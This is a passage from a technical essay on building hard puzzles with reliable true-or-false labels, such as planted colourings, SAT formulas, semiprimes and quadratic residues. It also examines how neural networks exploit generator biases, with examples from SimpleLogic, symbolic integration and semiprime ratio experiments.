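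The failure of low-degree polynomials on a problem is no longer a general reason to expect the problem to be hard. These polynomials combine the presence or absence of links in small groups, and the *low-degree conjecture* held that when they fail on a noisy, symmetric problem, every fast algorithm fails too. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version about slower algorithms. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the standard version by constructing graphs in which every small group of links behaves exactly like coin tosses, yet a test that runs in time proportional to n² distinguishes them from random graphs, even after some noise is added. Mao builds these graphs from algebraic codes, and the test doesn't find planted cliques.

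Cryptographers still rely on planted cliques. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) built public-key encryption in November from a planted clique assumption and a second assumption about noisy equations. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, none on planted clique. This is only weak evidence that the problem is hard, since a missing result may mean that nobody tried.

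Even if the conjecture is true, planted cliques are much easier to solve than semiprimes of the same length. A program can find the planted clique by trying every group of about 2 log₂ n nodes, because a clique larger than the natural ones is almost certainly part of the planted one. This takes n^(O(log n)) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than the number of steps needed to factor a semiprime grows with its length.

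A graph with 1,000 nodes contains only about 3 × 10¹¹ cliques of all sizes, few enough for a computer to list. A graph with 10,000 nodes contains about 2 × 10²⁰, but it takes 50 million bits, or about 6 megabytes, to write down. A clique puzzle small enough for a model to read is therefore easy for a program, though still impossible for a person working by hand. By comparison, a 2048-bit semiprime takes only 256 bytes, and no published attack comes close to factoring it.

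### Planting a colouring

To plant a colouring, the maker gives each node a random colour and then adds random links, rejecting any that would join two nodes of the same colour. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found that this method is quiet over a wide range of densities, although naive planting in formulas isn't.

The difference comes from symmetry. How often a variable appears plain or negated in a formula gives a clue to its hidden value, but colours are interchangeable, and nodes of every colour have the same average degree. There is also a more exact reason. The recipe produces each graph with probability roughly proportional to its number of colourings, since the maker could have started from any of them. If nearly all random graphs of the same density have about the same number of colourings, this hardly changes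 which graphs turn up. *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2009) gives the condition that, per node in large graphs, the average logarithm of the number of solutions must equal the logarithm of the average number. Above a certain density the two differ, because a few unusual graphs with very many colourings dominate the average number.

The table shows what happens with five colours. A *cluster* is a group of colourings that someone can move between by changing a few nodes at a time. The first three thresholds come from earlier work by the same two physicists.

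| Average degree | Purely random graphs | Planted graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.8 | Almost all colourings form one cluster | The same |
| 12.8 to 13.2 | Colourings split into exponentially many clusters | The same, with the planted colouring in one of them |
| 13.2 to 13.7 | A few clusters hold most colourings | The planted cluster outweighs all the others together |
| 13.7 to 16 | No colouring | Only the planted cluster remains, and no known fast method finds it |
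| Above 16 | No colouring | Only the planted cluster remains, and message passing finds it |

With five colours, colouring is easy at low average degrees and becomes hard as the degree approaches 13.7, in both planted and random graphs. It becomes easy again at a degree of 16, or (q − 1)² for q colours. This limit depends on how far information about a node's colour spreads. Knowing one node's colour rules out only one colour for each neighbour, so the signal weakens by a factor of q − 1 at every step. With average degree d, about d^t nodes lie t steps away. Their signals vary independently, so together they are only about √(d^t) times as strong as one signal. The combined signal therefore changes by a factor of √d / (q − 1) per step, and it grows only if d is larger than (q − 1)².

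Krzakala and Zdeborová checked this on graphs with 100,000 nodes. Belief propagation found the planted colouring from a random start only above degree 16. Simulated annealing and a local search program also failed at degrees between 13.7 and 16. With three colours, the lowest and highest thresholds coincide at 4, so planted 3-colourings are easy to find at every degree. Much of this analysis uses unproved methods from statistical physics, although Dimitris Achlioptas and Amin Coja-Oghlan had proved that planted and random graphs match at degrees up to a somewhat lower limit.

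Five colours and an average degree of 15 look suitable for trusted labels. A random graph with n nodes and average degree d has about 5^n × (4/5)^(dn/2) expected 5-colourings, a number that shrinks as n grows once d exceeds 14.4. With 500 nodes and degree 15, the chance that an unplanted graph has a 5-colouring is below one in a billion, so the maker can label it "not 5-colourable" without a certificate. Four colours work less well because the threshold is then 9.6, which is above the degree where planted 4-colourings become easy to find. Nobody appears to have timed modern solvers on such 500-node graphs, so a maker would need to do that first.

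Even where the planted colouring's cluster is the only one, the graph has other valid colourings. Renaming the five colours gives 120 versions of any colouring. At degree 15, about 9% of nodes also have no neighbours of at least one other colour, so any one of them can switch to that colour without changing the rest of the graph. The degree must exceed about 30 before almost every node is fixed, and the puzzle is easy there. A statement such as "every 5-colouring gives nodes 12 and 80 different colours" may therefore be false even if it holds in the planted colouring.

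A puzzle maker who needs a single answer can use *locked* problems, Zdeborová and Krzakala's term for problems in which changing one variable in a solution always breaks a constraint. An example is a formula in which each clause requires exactly one of its three variables to be true. Planted instances of these problems can have a single solution, or a pair of opposite ones, and still be hard for message passing and local search. They may be easier for backtracking solvers than ordinary formulas are, since setting one variable forces the values of more of the others.

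Quiet planting rules out tests that are almost always right, but a program may still guess better than chance, because graphs with planted colourings have fewer triangles. A node's neighbours all avoid its colour, so two of them are more likely than usual to share a colour, which prevents a link between them. With q colours, this lowers the expected number of triangles by a fraction 1/(q − 1)². At degree 15 with five colours, the expected number falls from about 562 to 527, against a standard deviation of about 24. Counting triangles therefore identifies the planted graph about 77% of the time, however many nodes there are. The maker can match the triangle counts of planted and unplanted graphs, but loops of four links are still slightly too common in planted graphs, and longer loops have similar biases.

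### Planting a Hamiltonian cycle

To hide a Hamiltonian cycle, the maker puts the nodes in a random order, links each to the next and the last to the first, then adds random links. This leaves a trace, because every node has at least two links. A random graph with 1,000 nodes and an average of 6 links per node has about 17 nodes with fewer than two links, so it can't contain a Hamiltonian cycle. A program could label nearly every graph correctly by checking for such nodes.

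Adding more links doesn't help. In a random graph with 1,000 nodes, Hamiltonian cycles appear naturally once the nodes average about 9 links, almost as soon as every node has at least two, and fast programs can find them. The maker could instead give every node exactly three links by adding a random pairing of the nodes to the planted cycle, but Robert Robinson and Nicholas Wormald proved in 1992 that almost all graphs with three links per node have a Hamiltonian cycle. To produce false statements, the maker would then have to build in a defect that rules out such a cycle, and a model could learn to recognise the defect.

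### Why random isomorphism puzzles are easy

To plant an isomorphism, the maker draws a graph, renames its nodes at random, and publishes both versions. There are about 10^2567 ways to rename 1,000 nodes, which makes the puzzle look hopeless. A simple method called *colour refinement* nevertheless solves it almost at once. (Its "colours" are only labels and have nothing to do with the colourings above.)

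1. Label each node with its degree. In a random graph with 1,000 nodes and link probability 1/2, at most about 25 nodes typically share any one degree.
2. Extend each label with the list of its neighbours' labels. Two nodes with the same degree almost certainly have different numbers of neighbours in some degree class.
3. Repeat until no new differences appear, then match nodes with identical labels across the two graphs.

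László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow proved that this works for almost all graphs with link probability 1/2. In *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism*, Anastos, Kwan and Moore (2024) extended fast isomorphism testing to random graphs of every density. They also proved that colour refinement succeeds on any graph after randomly adding and removing about n log n links, so a small random change is enough to make a hard example easy.

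The plain method fails on regular graphs because every node has the same degree, which leaves it no differences to start from. But *Canonical labelling of random regular graphs* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method that works for almost all of them. Some specially designed graphs force refinement methods to take exponential time, but they aren't necessarily hard for other methods. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, describe a family of graphs that simple refinement fails on but that can be solved in linear time. Their algorithm handles every pair of graphs in time n^(O(log n)).

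The labels are also easy to guess. Isomorphic graphs always have the same number of links, so if the false examples are pairs of unrelated random graphs, counting links identifies all but about one in 1,250 of them.

### Comparing the families

The table assumes the maker follows the better recipes for each family. The numbers in the formula row are for the 4-SAT mix with 400 variables and 11 clauses per variable.

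| Family | Known traces | Best attack | Is the answer unique? | Stating it in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | None known if the primes are random and equally long | Number field sieve; 2048 bits is out of reach | Always | Very easy: 617 digits for 2048 bits |
| Formulas | Bias in groups of three literals | Backtracking and local search; time both | Usually not: about 6 variables can change alone | Moderate: 4,400 clauses |
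| Clique | Extra links and higher degrees | Guessing members, then spectral or message-passing methods | About 98% of the time for 20 nodes in 1,000 | Hard: about 250,000 links for 1,000 nodes |
| Colouring | Too few triangles, too many four-link loops | Message passing above (q − 1)²; no known fast method just below it | No, though only one cluster may remain | Moderate: 3,750 links for 500 nodes |
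| Hamiltonian cycle | No node with fewer than two links | Fast search in dense random graphs | Usually not | Moderate: 3,000 links for 1,000 nodes |
| Isomorphism | Equal link counts and degrees | Colour refinement, almost instantly | Almost always in random graphs | Hard: two full graphs |

Semiprimes are the best choice on every count here, but they may not stay hard to factor. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that no AI company has publicly announced a break of RSA. A supervisor who also keeps a generator for formulas or colourings would still have hard puzzles if someone found a fast way to factor.

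## Turning instances into balanced true-or-false statements

Every planted formula has a solution, so the statement "this formula can be satisfied" would always be labelled "true". Planted cliques and colourings have the same problem. A supervisor needs about as many false statements as true ones, and the false ones should be just as hard to settle.

### Asking about the hidden solution

The maker can write a statement about the solution, such as "variable 17 is true", and label it true or false by checking the hidden assignment. If a coin toss decided each variable, about half of these statements are true. But the label is correct only if every solution gives variable 17 the same value. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, calls such a variable *frozen*.

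Semiprimes always pass this test because each has only one prime factorization. Formulas often fail it. *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions* explains that naive planting in 3-SAT favours formulas with many solutions, and that the expected number of solutions is exponentially larger than in random satisfiable formulas. In the two-solution formulas of Achlioptas and colleagues, no variable has the same value in every solution, because each variable takes opposite values in the two hidden solutions. The maker could instead state that variables 17 and 40 have the same value as each other. That statement is either true in both hidden solutions or false in both, but its truth could still differ in a third solution.

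A solver can check whether a variable is frozen. If the hidden assignment makes variable 17 true, the maker adds the one-literal clause "not-17" and runs the solver again. If the solver proves that the new formula has no solution, variable 17 is true in every solution of the original. To check whether every variable is frozen, the maker instead adds a single clause that only the hidden assignment violates. For example, if that assignment makes A and C true and B false, the clause is "not-A or B or not-C". Both checks work only for formulas small enough for the solver to finish.

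Searching random formulas for ones with a single solution takes much more computation. In *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances*, Žnidarič had to solve about 10 billion random formulas with 40 variables and a clause density of 3 to find 1,000 with exactly one solution.

For larger planted formulas, the maker can estimate from the density how many variables are unfrozen. A variable can change on its own unless it supplies the only true literal in some clause. In the 4-SAT mix recommended earlier, 37.5% of clauses have just one true literal. At 11 clauses per variable, a variable supplies that literal in 4.125 clauses on average, and in none with probability e^−4.125, or 1.6%. With 400 variables, six or seven can therefore change alone, and by a rough estimate one or two more can change together with others. About 2% of statements like "variable 17 is true" would have no definite answer.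 The maker can avoid most of these without a solver by skipping any variable that never supplies the only true literal.

A stricter filter that kept only variables supplying the sole true literal in at least four clauses would do more harm than good. Such variables are almost certainly frozen, but selecting them brings back a planting bias. Each variable appears about 44 times, and the selected ones have on average 1.3 more appearances with the correct sign than the intended mix would give. Guessing a variable's value from its more common sign would therefore be right about 58% of the time.

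At a density of 28, only about one formula in a hundred would have an unfrozen variable, but the hidden solution may become easy to find once the density passes roughly 20.

Locked problems are better suited to this kind of statement. For example, suppose each constraint requires exactly two of its five variables to be true, and each variable appears in four constraints. According to Zdeborová and Krzakala, large planted instances like this almost always have a single solution, and message passing starts to find it only when each variable appears in about five constraints. Only 40% of the variables are true in the solution, so the maker has to ask about equal numbers of true and false ones. For locked problems with a pair of opposite solutions, the statement should compare two variables, as in "variables 17 and 40 have the same value".

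### Mixing planted and unplanted instances

If half the formulas are planted and the rest are random ones too dense to have a solution, the statement "this formula can be satisfied" is true half the time. But it is then true only for the planted formulas, so any trace of planting helps predict the label.

The false labels are also less certain. Gamarnik describes two proofs from 2026, one by Carenini and one by an internal OpenAI model, that for every clause length, random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at a fixed density. For 3-SAT, physicists predict that this density is near 4.267. Vorobyev (2026) proved in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* that random formulas at density 4.268 are unsatisfiable with high probability.

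"High probability" describes what happens as formulas grow. Vorobyev's proof shows that the chance of a solution shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by n, but this gives no useful error rate for a formula with 300 variables. The expected number of solutions gives a numerical bound, since the chance of a solution can't be larger than that. For 300 variables at a density of 4.268, the expected number is about 10^16, so the bound doesn't help determine the label. The expected number drops below one only above a density of 5.19, so the 3-SAT recipe's density of 5.5 is safe.

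Nearer the threshold, a solver can supply a proof instead. One common kind uses *resolution*, which combines a clause containing a variable with a clause containing its negation. For example, "A or B" and "not-A or C" together imply "B or C", because A is either true or false. A chain of such steps that ends in a clause with no literals proves the formula unsatisfiable, and a separate program can check every step. *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* (2024) trained a network to write these proofs, and notes that proof size is a major difficulty in certifying the results of ordinary solvers.

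Solving time also rises steeply with the number of variables. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) timed a standard way of producing a balanced pair near the threshold, which is to draw random formulas and run the solver CaDiCaL on them until one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula have turned up. This took 9 milliseconds with 100 variables and about 4 seconds with 250. They extrapolated that it would take about a day with 500 variables and 300,000 years with 1,000.

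Their own generator needs no solver and makes a pair with 1,000 variables in 39 milliseconds. For the unsatisfiable formula, it picks three variables and includes all eight clauses that can be made by choosing their signs. Every assignment violates one of the eight, so the label is certain. But this is a bad choice for trusted labels, because a program that looks for eight clauses on the same three variables would get every label right. Even two such clauses are uncommon in a random formula with 200 variables.

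A network can learn to do this without being told to. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained one on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three small contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. It classified the test formulas with 100% accuracy. When they examined its internal workings, it seemed to have memorised the contradictions, and they found no evidence that it had learned how to prove unsatisfiability in general.

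A network trained on correct labels of this kind may also learn nothing useful. Gal and colleagues trained a network on naively planted formulas and formulas with a built-in contradiction, then tested it on ordinary 3-SAT formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Its accuracy stayed just above chance no matter how much data they used. They attribute this to a mismatch between the training and test formulas, and accuracy rose to 64% when they matched the training formulas to the test set's statistics. The network would also have failed in this way if it had only learned to spot the built-in contradictions. They also warn that models trained on generated formulas may overfit to the generator's regularities.

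### Pairs that differ in one literal

Selsam and colleagues wanted to prevent their main network, NeuroSAT, from relying on what they call "crude statistics". They trained it on pairs of formulas that differ in a single literal, one satisfiable and one not. Their generator makes a pair as follows:

1. Draw a random clause, usually with about four literals, and add it to the formula.
2. Ask a solver, Minisat, whether the formula still has a solution. If it does, return to step 1.
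3. When a clause finally makes the formula unsatisfiable, save this version as the unsatisfiable member.
4. Negate one literal in that last clause to get the satisfiable member.

Step 4 always works. If the last clause removed every remaining solution, all of that clause's literals must have been false in each of those solutions. Negating any one literal therefore makes the clause true in all those solutions. For example, "A or B", "A or not-B" and "not-A or C" force A and C to be true. Adding "not-A or not-C" leaves no solution, but adding "A or not-C" instead keeps all the old solutions.

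With 40 variables, a pair has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals. The two members have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and almost the same number of negated literals. Selsam and colleagues first tried an ordinary sequence-reading network, which couldn't get above 50% accuracy even on its training examples.

NeuroSAT did much better. It keeps a list of numbers for each literal and clause, and repeatedly updates each list using those of its neighbours. After training on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, it classified 85% of 40-variable test formulas correctly. It was more accurate on unsatisfiable formulas (96%) than on satisfiable ones (73%) because it answered "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until it found a solution. For 70% of the satisfiable formulas, Selsam and colleagues could read a full solution from the network's activations by sorting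 the literals into two clusters, even though the training labels had never included a solution. This is encouraging for trusted labels, because one true-or-false bit per formula was enough to train the network to search for solutions once the easy statistical cues were removed.

Later work confirmed that the pairs are difficult. In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) retrained NeuroSAT on pairs and measured 96.0% accuracy on small formulas (10 to 40 variables) but only 78.0% on medium ones (40 to 200). NeuroSAT scored 99.6% on medium formulas that imitate the clustered structure of industrial problems. Li, Guo and Si attribute the lower score on pairs to the one-literal difference. Networks trained on the pairs also transferred better to other kinds of formula than networks trained on other sets. When the task was to output a solution, NeuroSAT succeeded on 79.8% of the small satisfiable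 formulas and 37.3% of the medium ones. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) lists 5.2% for formulas with 200 to 400 variables.

These networks seem to search for solutions rather than proofs. In *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, Chen and Yang (2019) showed how a graph network could imitate WalkSAT, and conjectured that such networks can't learn to prove unsatisfiability. Li and colleagues found that trained networks behave like greedy local search, changing many variables at first and then settling on an assignment that violates few clauses.

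A network's failure doesn't show that a formula is hard, though. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, give a pair of three-variable formulas that a standard graph network can't tell apart. One formula requires x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃, which has a solution. The other changes the last condition to x₂ = x₃, which leaves no solution. When the conditions are written as clauses, every literal appears in exactly two clauses in both formulas, so the network's updates are identical. Gaussian elimination immediately shows which formula has a solution. Peltonen and Wattenhofer also prove that much more powerful graph networks can't tell apart larger 3-SAT pairs of this sort, but they find that the literals in random formulas are mostly easy to distinguish.

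The main drawback of NeuroSAT's procedure is that a solver has to run after every new clause, which limits how large the formulas can be. A planted formula might avoid this. The maker could take the 4-SAT mix at a density of 11 and choose four variables that each supply the only true literal in at least four clauses. If all four variables are frozen, adding a clause on them whose literals are all false under the hidden assignment would make the formula unsatisfiable. Negating one literal in the new clause would give the satisfiable partner. By a rough estimate, with 400 variables, fewer than 1% of the formulas labeled unsatisfiable would actually be satisfiable. Choosing well-supported variables does little harm, because both formulas in the pair contain them and the new clause is one of about 4,400. Nobody appears to have tested this method.

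In either version, the maker has to shuffle the clauses. Otherwise the one that decides the label is always last.

### Statements that leak and statements that don't

The maker of a semiprime N can write true and false statements about it without a solver, but some statements are much easier to settle than N is to factor. One example is "the two prime factors of N leave the same remainder on division by 4". An odd prime leaves either 1 or 3. If both factors leave the same remainder, N leaves 1, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 3 = 9, which also leaves 1. If the remainders differ, N leaves 3. Anyone can therefore settle the statement from the last two digits of N. For example, 77 leaves 1, and its factors 7 and 11 both leave 3, while 10403 leaves 3 because its factors 101 and 103 leave 1 and 3.

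Cryptographers have found statements for which this can't happen unless the underlying problem is easy. A *hard-core bit* of a one-way function is a yes-or-no fact about the hidden input that no fast program can guess noticeably better than a coin toss. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a construction that works for every one-way function. Applied to a semiprime, it takes these steps:

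1. Write the smaller prime p in binary.
2. Draw a random string s of the same length, and publish it with N.
3. State that p has an odd number of 1s in the positions where s has a 1.

For N = 77, p is 7, or 111 in binary. If s is 101, it picks out two 1s, so the statement is false. Exactly half of all possible strings s make the statement true, so the labels are balanced without any adjustment.

The proof turns any program that guesses these labels into a program that factors N. If the program is always right, a solver can use strings with a single 1 to read off p bit by bit. If it is right only 90% of the time, the solver can find a bit of p by drawing a random string s and asking for the labels of s and of s with that position flipped. The correct labels differ exactly when the bit is 1. Both answers are right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many random strings gives the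 bit.

If the program is right only slightly more than half the time, asking it two questions introduces too many errors. Goldreich and Levin solved this by guessing the correct answers for a few random strings and adding those answers together to get answers for many combinations of the strings. The solver then asks the program only one question in each pair, and can reject wrong guesses by checking whether the resulting p divides N.

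The same statement works for a formula with a single solution if s selects variables instead of bits. It doesn't work for the 4-SAT mix, because a random half of 400 variables almost always includes one that isn't frozen. A model that has found p still has to count the 1s correctly, so some of its mistakes may have nothing to do with factoring.

Bits of an encrypted message can also serve as labels. In RSA, the maker chooses a secret number x below N, raises it to a public power e, and publishes the remainder after dividing by N. For example, 4^7 = 16384 leaves a remainder of 60 when divided by 77, and no other number below 77 has a seventh power with that remainder. The statement "the number below 77 whose seventh power leaves a remainder of 60 when divided by 77 is even" is therefore true.

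Werner Alexi, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and Claus Schnorr proved in the 1980s that guessing whether x is even or odd with noticeably better accuracy than chance is as hard as recovering all of x. The argument is simple when the guesses are always right. Multiplying the encryption of x by 2^e gives the encryption of 2x. If x is below N/2, 2x is smaller than N and stays even. Otherwise the remainder after dividing by N is 2x − N, which is odd because N is odd. Whether the remainder is even or odd therefore shows which half of the range x is in, and further doublings narrow x down to a single value. Later work extended the result to the other bits of x. Recovering x may be easier than factoring N, though nobody knows a faster way to do it in general.

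### Squares modulo a semiprime

Another statement that suits trusted labels is "a is a square modulo N", meaning that some whole number's square leaves remainder a when divided by N. Such an a is called a *quadratic residue*. If a shares no factor with N, it is a square modulo N exactly when it is a square modulo both prime factors of N. The maker knows these primes, so they can check this quickly.

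For N = 77, the squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The *Jacobi symbol* of a number combines the two tests by multiplying together one value for each prime, which is +1 if the number is a square modulo that prime and −1 if it is not.

| a | Modulo 7 | Modulo 11 | Jacobi symbol | Square modulo 77? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Square (+1) | Square (+1) | +1 | Yes, 2² = 4 |
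| 6 | Not a square (−1) | Not a square (−1) | +1 | No |
| 2 | Square (+1) | Not a square (−1) | −1 | No |

The Jacobi symbol can be computed quickly without knowing the primes, by a method similar to Euclid's algorithm. If the symbol is −1, a is not a square, so the maker must not use such numbers. If it is +1, a may or may not be a square. Modulo 77, for example, 4 and 6 both have symbol +1, but only 4 is a square. Sixty numbers below 77 share no factor with it. Thirty of them have symbol −1, and the other thirty consist of 15 squares and 15 non-squares.

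To make a statement that a number is a square modulo N, the maker tosses a coin to decide whether it will be true or false. For a true statement, they square a random number and take the remainder modulo N. For a false one, they also multiply the square by a number that is not a square modulo either prime factor of N before taking the remainder. When N is large, both methods give random-looking numbers about as long as N, so nobody could recognize a square at a glance, as they could with 4. One semiprime N can supply as many labels as the supervisor wants.

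Multiplying a by the square of a random number turns a into a random number of the same kind without changing the answer. If a program did noticeably better than guessing on average for some N, someone could therefore settle almost every question about that N by repeating this step and counting the program's answers. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali based an encryption scheme on the difficulty of these questions in 1982. Nobody has proved that they are as hard as factoring, but no one has published a fast method that avoids factoring. As with hard-core bits, this reasoning is about large numbers and doesn't show how hard the questions are at a particular size.

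Quadratic residues also fix the leak in the statement about remainders. If the maker uses only semiprimes N that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, the two prime factors either both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 3. Deciding which is equivalent to deciding whether −1 is a square modulo N. The Jacobi symbol of −1 is +1 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the answer.

### Balance, wording and negation

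A hard question can still give predictable labels if the maker words it carelessly. These rules prevent the most common problems:

- **Choose the label first.** Toss a coin for each statement and then build an instance to match, using the same program for both outcomes. Do this separately for every size and type of puzzle. If large semiprimes came mostly with true statements, the length of N would help predict the label.
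- **Negate half the statements.** If every statement says "a is a square modulo N", a feature for "is a square" agrees with the labels as well as a feature for truth does. Adding "a is not a square modulo N" separates them. True and false statements should contain "not" equally often, and the same goes for word pairs like "odd" and "even".
- **Make the two versions exact opposites.** If variable 17 isn't frozen, "every solution makes variable 17 true" and "every solution makes variable 17 false" are both false. Burns's consistency search would then penalise a probe for being right, because it expects the two probabilities to add up to one. The correct negation is "some solution makes variable 17 false".
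- **Keep pairs together.** Someone who knows the label of one formula in a NeuroSAT pair also knows the other. If the supervisor uses some labels to choose a feature and others to test it, both members have to go in the same group.
- **Score true and false statements separately.** NeuroSAT's overall accuracy of 85% hides the fact that it usually answered "unsatisfiable" when it hadn't found a solution. A model that defaults to "false" whenever it fails would look accurate on the false statements without having solved any of them.

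## Checking whether labels can be guessed without solving

Careful wording doesn't help if the label can be guessed from the puzzle without solving it. Several times, researchers have trained a network on generated problems, seen it score above 90%, and then found that it had learned patterns left by the generator instead of how to solve the problems. Their mistakes suggest what a puzzle maker should check before relying on a set of labels.

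### Networks that learned the generator

An early example comes from *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, which also proved the limits on generators described earlier. One database query is *contained* in another if, for every possible database, the second returns everything the first does. Deciding this is NP-hard, so labelling millions of pairs with a theorem prover would take too long. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster used a prover to label a small set of pairs, then turned each into 99 more with rewrites that can't change the answer. After training on 15 million pairs, their networks averaged 94.2% on 500,000 test pairs made by the same procedure from a new starting set.

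They suspected this was too good and made two more test sets without the rewrites. One held all 537,477,120 pairs of queries with two conditions each. Accuracy was lower, even though answering "not contained" every time would have scored above 90%. The other held 250,000 pairs of long queries, with equal numbers of both answers, and accuracy was lower still. The paper shows these results only in a chart, without stating the percentages. Long queries are harder, which may explain part of the second drop, but it can't explain the first.

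The rewrites probably cause the trace. One of them merges two variables in the first query, which can never undo a containment but can create one. The generator can therefore safely use this rewrite only on pairs labelled "contained", and those pairs end up with fewer distinct variables.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied much easier problems. Each problem in their collection, SimpleLogic, lists some facts ("Alice is happy") and rules ("if happy and smart, then sad"), and the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows. A program can do this by applying the rules until they produce no new facts, which takes at most six steps. Before training BERT, an early language model, they worked out by hand a set of parameters with which it would solve every problem. The network was therefore large enough, so any failure was a failure to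 learn.

The problems came from two generators. The rules-first generator drew facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. The labels-first generator set which statements would be true and then drew rules consistent with them, which is a form of planting. On six-step problems, the network trained on labels-first problems scored 99.0% on labels-first problems and 69.2% on rules-first ones. The network trained on rules-first problems scored 95.5% on rules-first problems and 57.3% on labels-first ones.

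The networks had learned, among other things, to count rules. Adding a rule can make more conclusions follow, but it can't block one that already did, so problems with more rules have the answer "true" more often. In the rules-first set, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules had the answer "true", compared with 92.7% of those with 80. This bias comes from the logic itself, so it will appear in any natural sample unless someone removes it. Satisfiability problems have the opposite bias. Those with more clauses are less often satisfiable, because an extra clause can only remove solutions.

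Removing the correlation between a count and the label afterwards requires generating many extra problems. If a share P of the problems with a given count have the same label, the maker has to generate 0.5/(1 − P) times as many problems as they keep. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, so the maker would have to generate about 5.5 times as many. For one combination of fact count, rule count and average rule length, the share was 99.1%, which raises the multiple to about 56. Zhang and colleagues balanced only the rule count, for problems with up to 80 rules, and the transfer score rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. They concluded that removing all such statistics isn't feasible.

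That conclusion is less discouraging for someone who designs puzzles from scratch. If a generator gives every formula exactly 11 clauses per variable, the clause count can't help anyone guess the label. For squares modulo a semiprime, no fast program can find any useful statistic unless the underlying problem is easy.

### Integrals made backwards from their answers

*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) is the best-known example. It trained a network to find integrals. Because functions are easier to differentiate than to integrate, the paper's backward generator picked a random answer and differentiated it to get the question. Its forward generator picked a random question and kept it if SymPy, an algebra program, could integrate it.

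The table compares their results with those for SimpleLogic. An integral counts as solved if any of the network's 50 best attempts is right. Random guessing would score 50% on SimpleLogic and almost 0% on integrals.

| Problem | Generator used for training | Score on the same generator | Score on the other generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleLogic, six steps | Labels first | 99.0% | 69.2% |
| SimpleLogic, six steps | Rules first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
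| Integrals | Backward | 99.7% | 27.5% |
| Integrals | Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% |

Differences in length explain much of the gap. Backward questions averaged 70 symbols and their answers averaged 21, while forward questions averaged 19 and their answers averaged 50. A network trained on backward examples learns that integrating makes an expression shorter. It failed on x⁵ sin x, whose integral has six terms.

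Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, explained why backward generation almost always produces this imbalance. The derivative of sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))) is a product of four factors containing 4, 3, 2 and 1 functions, so an answer with four functions produces a question with ten. Lample and Charton had reported that their network scored 98.4% against 84.0% for the program Mathematica, but every question in that comparison came from the backward generator. Davis also noted that a differentiation program writes the factors of a product in a fixed order, which the network might have learned to rely on, though nobody had tested this.

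According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026), later work also found that up to 74% of the test expressions differed from a training expression only by a constant or a sign. Newer generators produce the questions that earlier ones missed, where the answer is about as long as the question, but the survey still recommends an independent test set.

The network had still learned some real integration, since it solved problems that SymPy couldn't, despite training only on examples that SymPy could. A proposed integral can also be checked by differentiating it, so a faulty pattern learned in training can make the network fail but can't make a wrong answer pass as right. True-or-false labels lack this safeguard, because a correct guess looks the same as an answer reached by solving the problem.

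### A bias in the size of semiprimes

Blake (2023), in *Integer Factorisation, Fermat & Machine Learning on a Classical Computer*, reported that a small network given only a 426-bit semiprime could tell with 72% accuracy whether the larger prime factor was between two and three times the smaller. Half the examples had ratios in that range, and the rest had ratios from 1.5 to 2 or from 3 to 3.5. Blake had expected accuracy no better than chance, asked others to repeat the experiment, and acknowledged that the training data might contain an accidental bias.

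The paper's code does contain such a shortcut. The program draws the smaller prime between 2^212 and 2^213 when the ratio is below 2, and between 2^211 and 2^212 when the ratio is 2 or more. It then keeps only 426-bit products, which lie between 2^425 and 2^426.

If the ratio is at most 3 and the smaller prime is at most 2^212, the product is at most 3 × 2^424, or 1.5 × 2^425. Products with a ratio between 1.5 and 2 can be anywhere up to 2^426. A semiprime in the top half of the range therefore never has a ratio between 2 and 3.

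A program could use this without any knowledge of factoring by answering "between two and three" whenever the product is below 1.32 × 2^425 and "outside" otherwise. This rule would be right about 71.8% of the time on the distributions in Blake's code. It would wrongly answer "outside" for only about 11% of the semiprimes whose ratio is between 2 and 3, and Blake noted that the network rarely made this mistake either. The sampling is therefore enough to explain the result.

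A more careful generator would reduce this leak but not eliminate it. For example, if two two-digit numbers have a product above 9,000, both must be above 90, so their ratio is close to 1. Statements about the ratio of the factors are therefore a poor choice for trusted labels, even when the primes are properly random.

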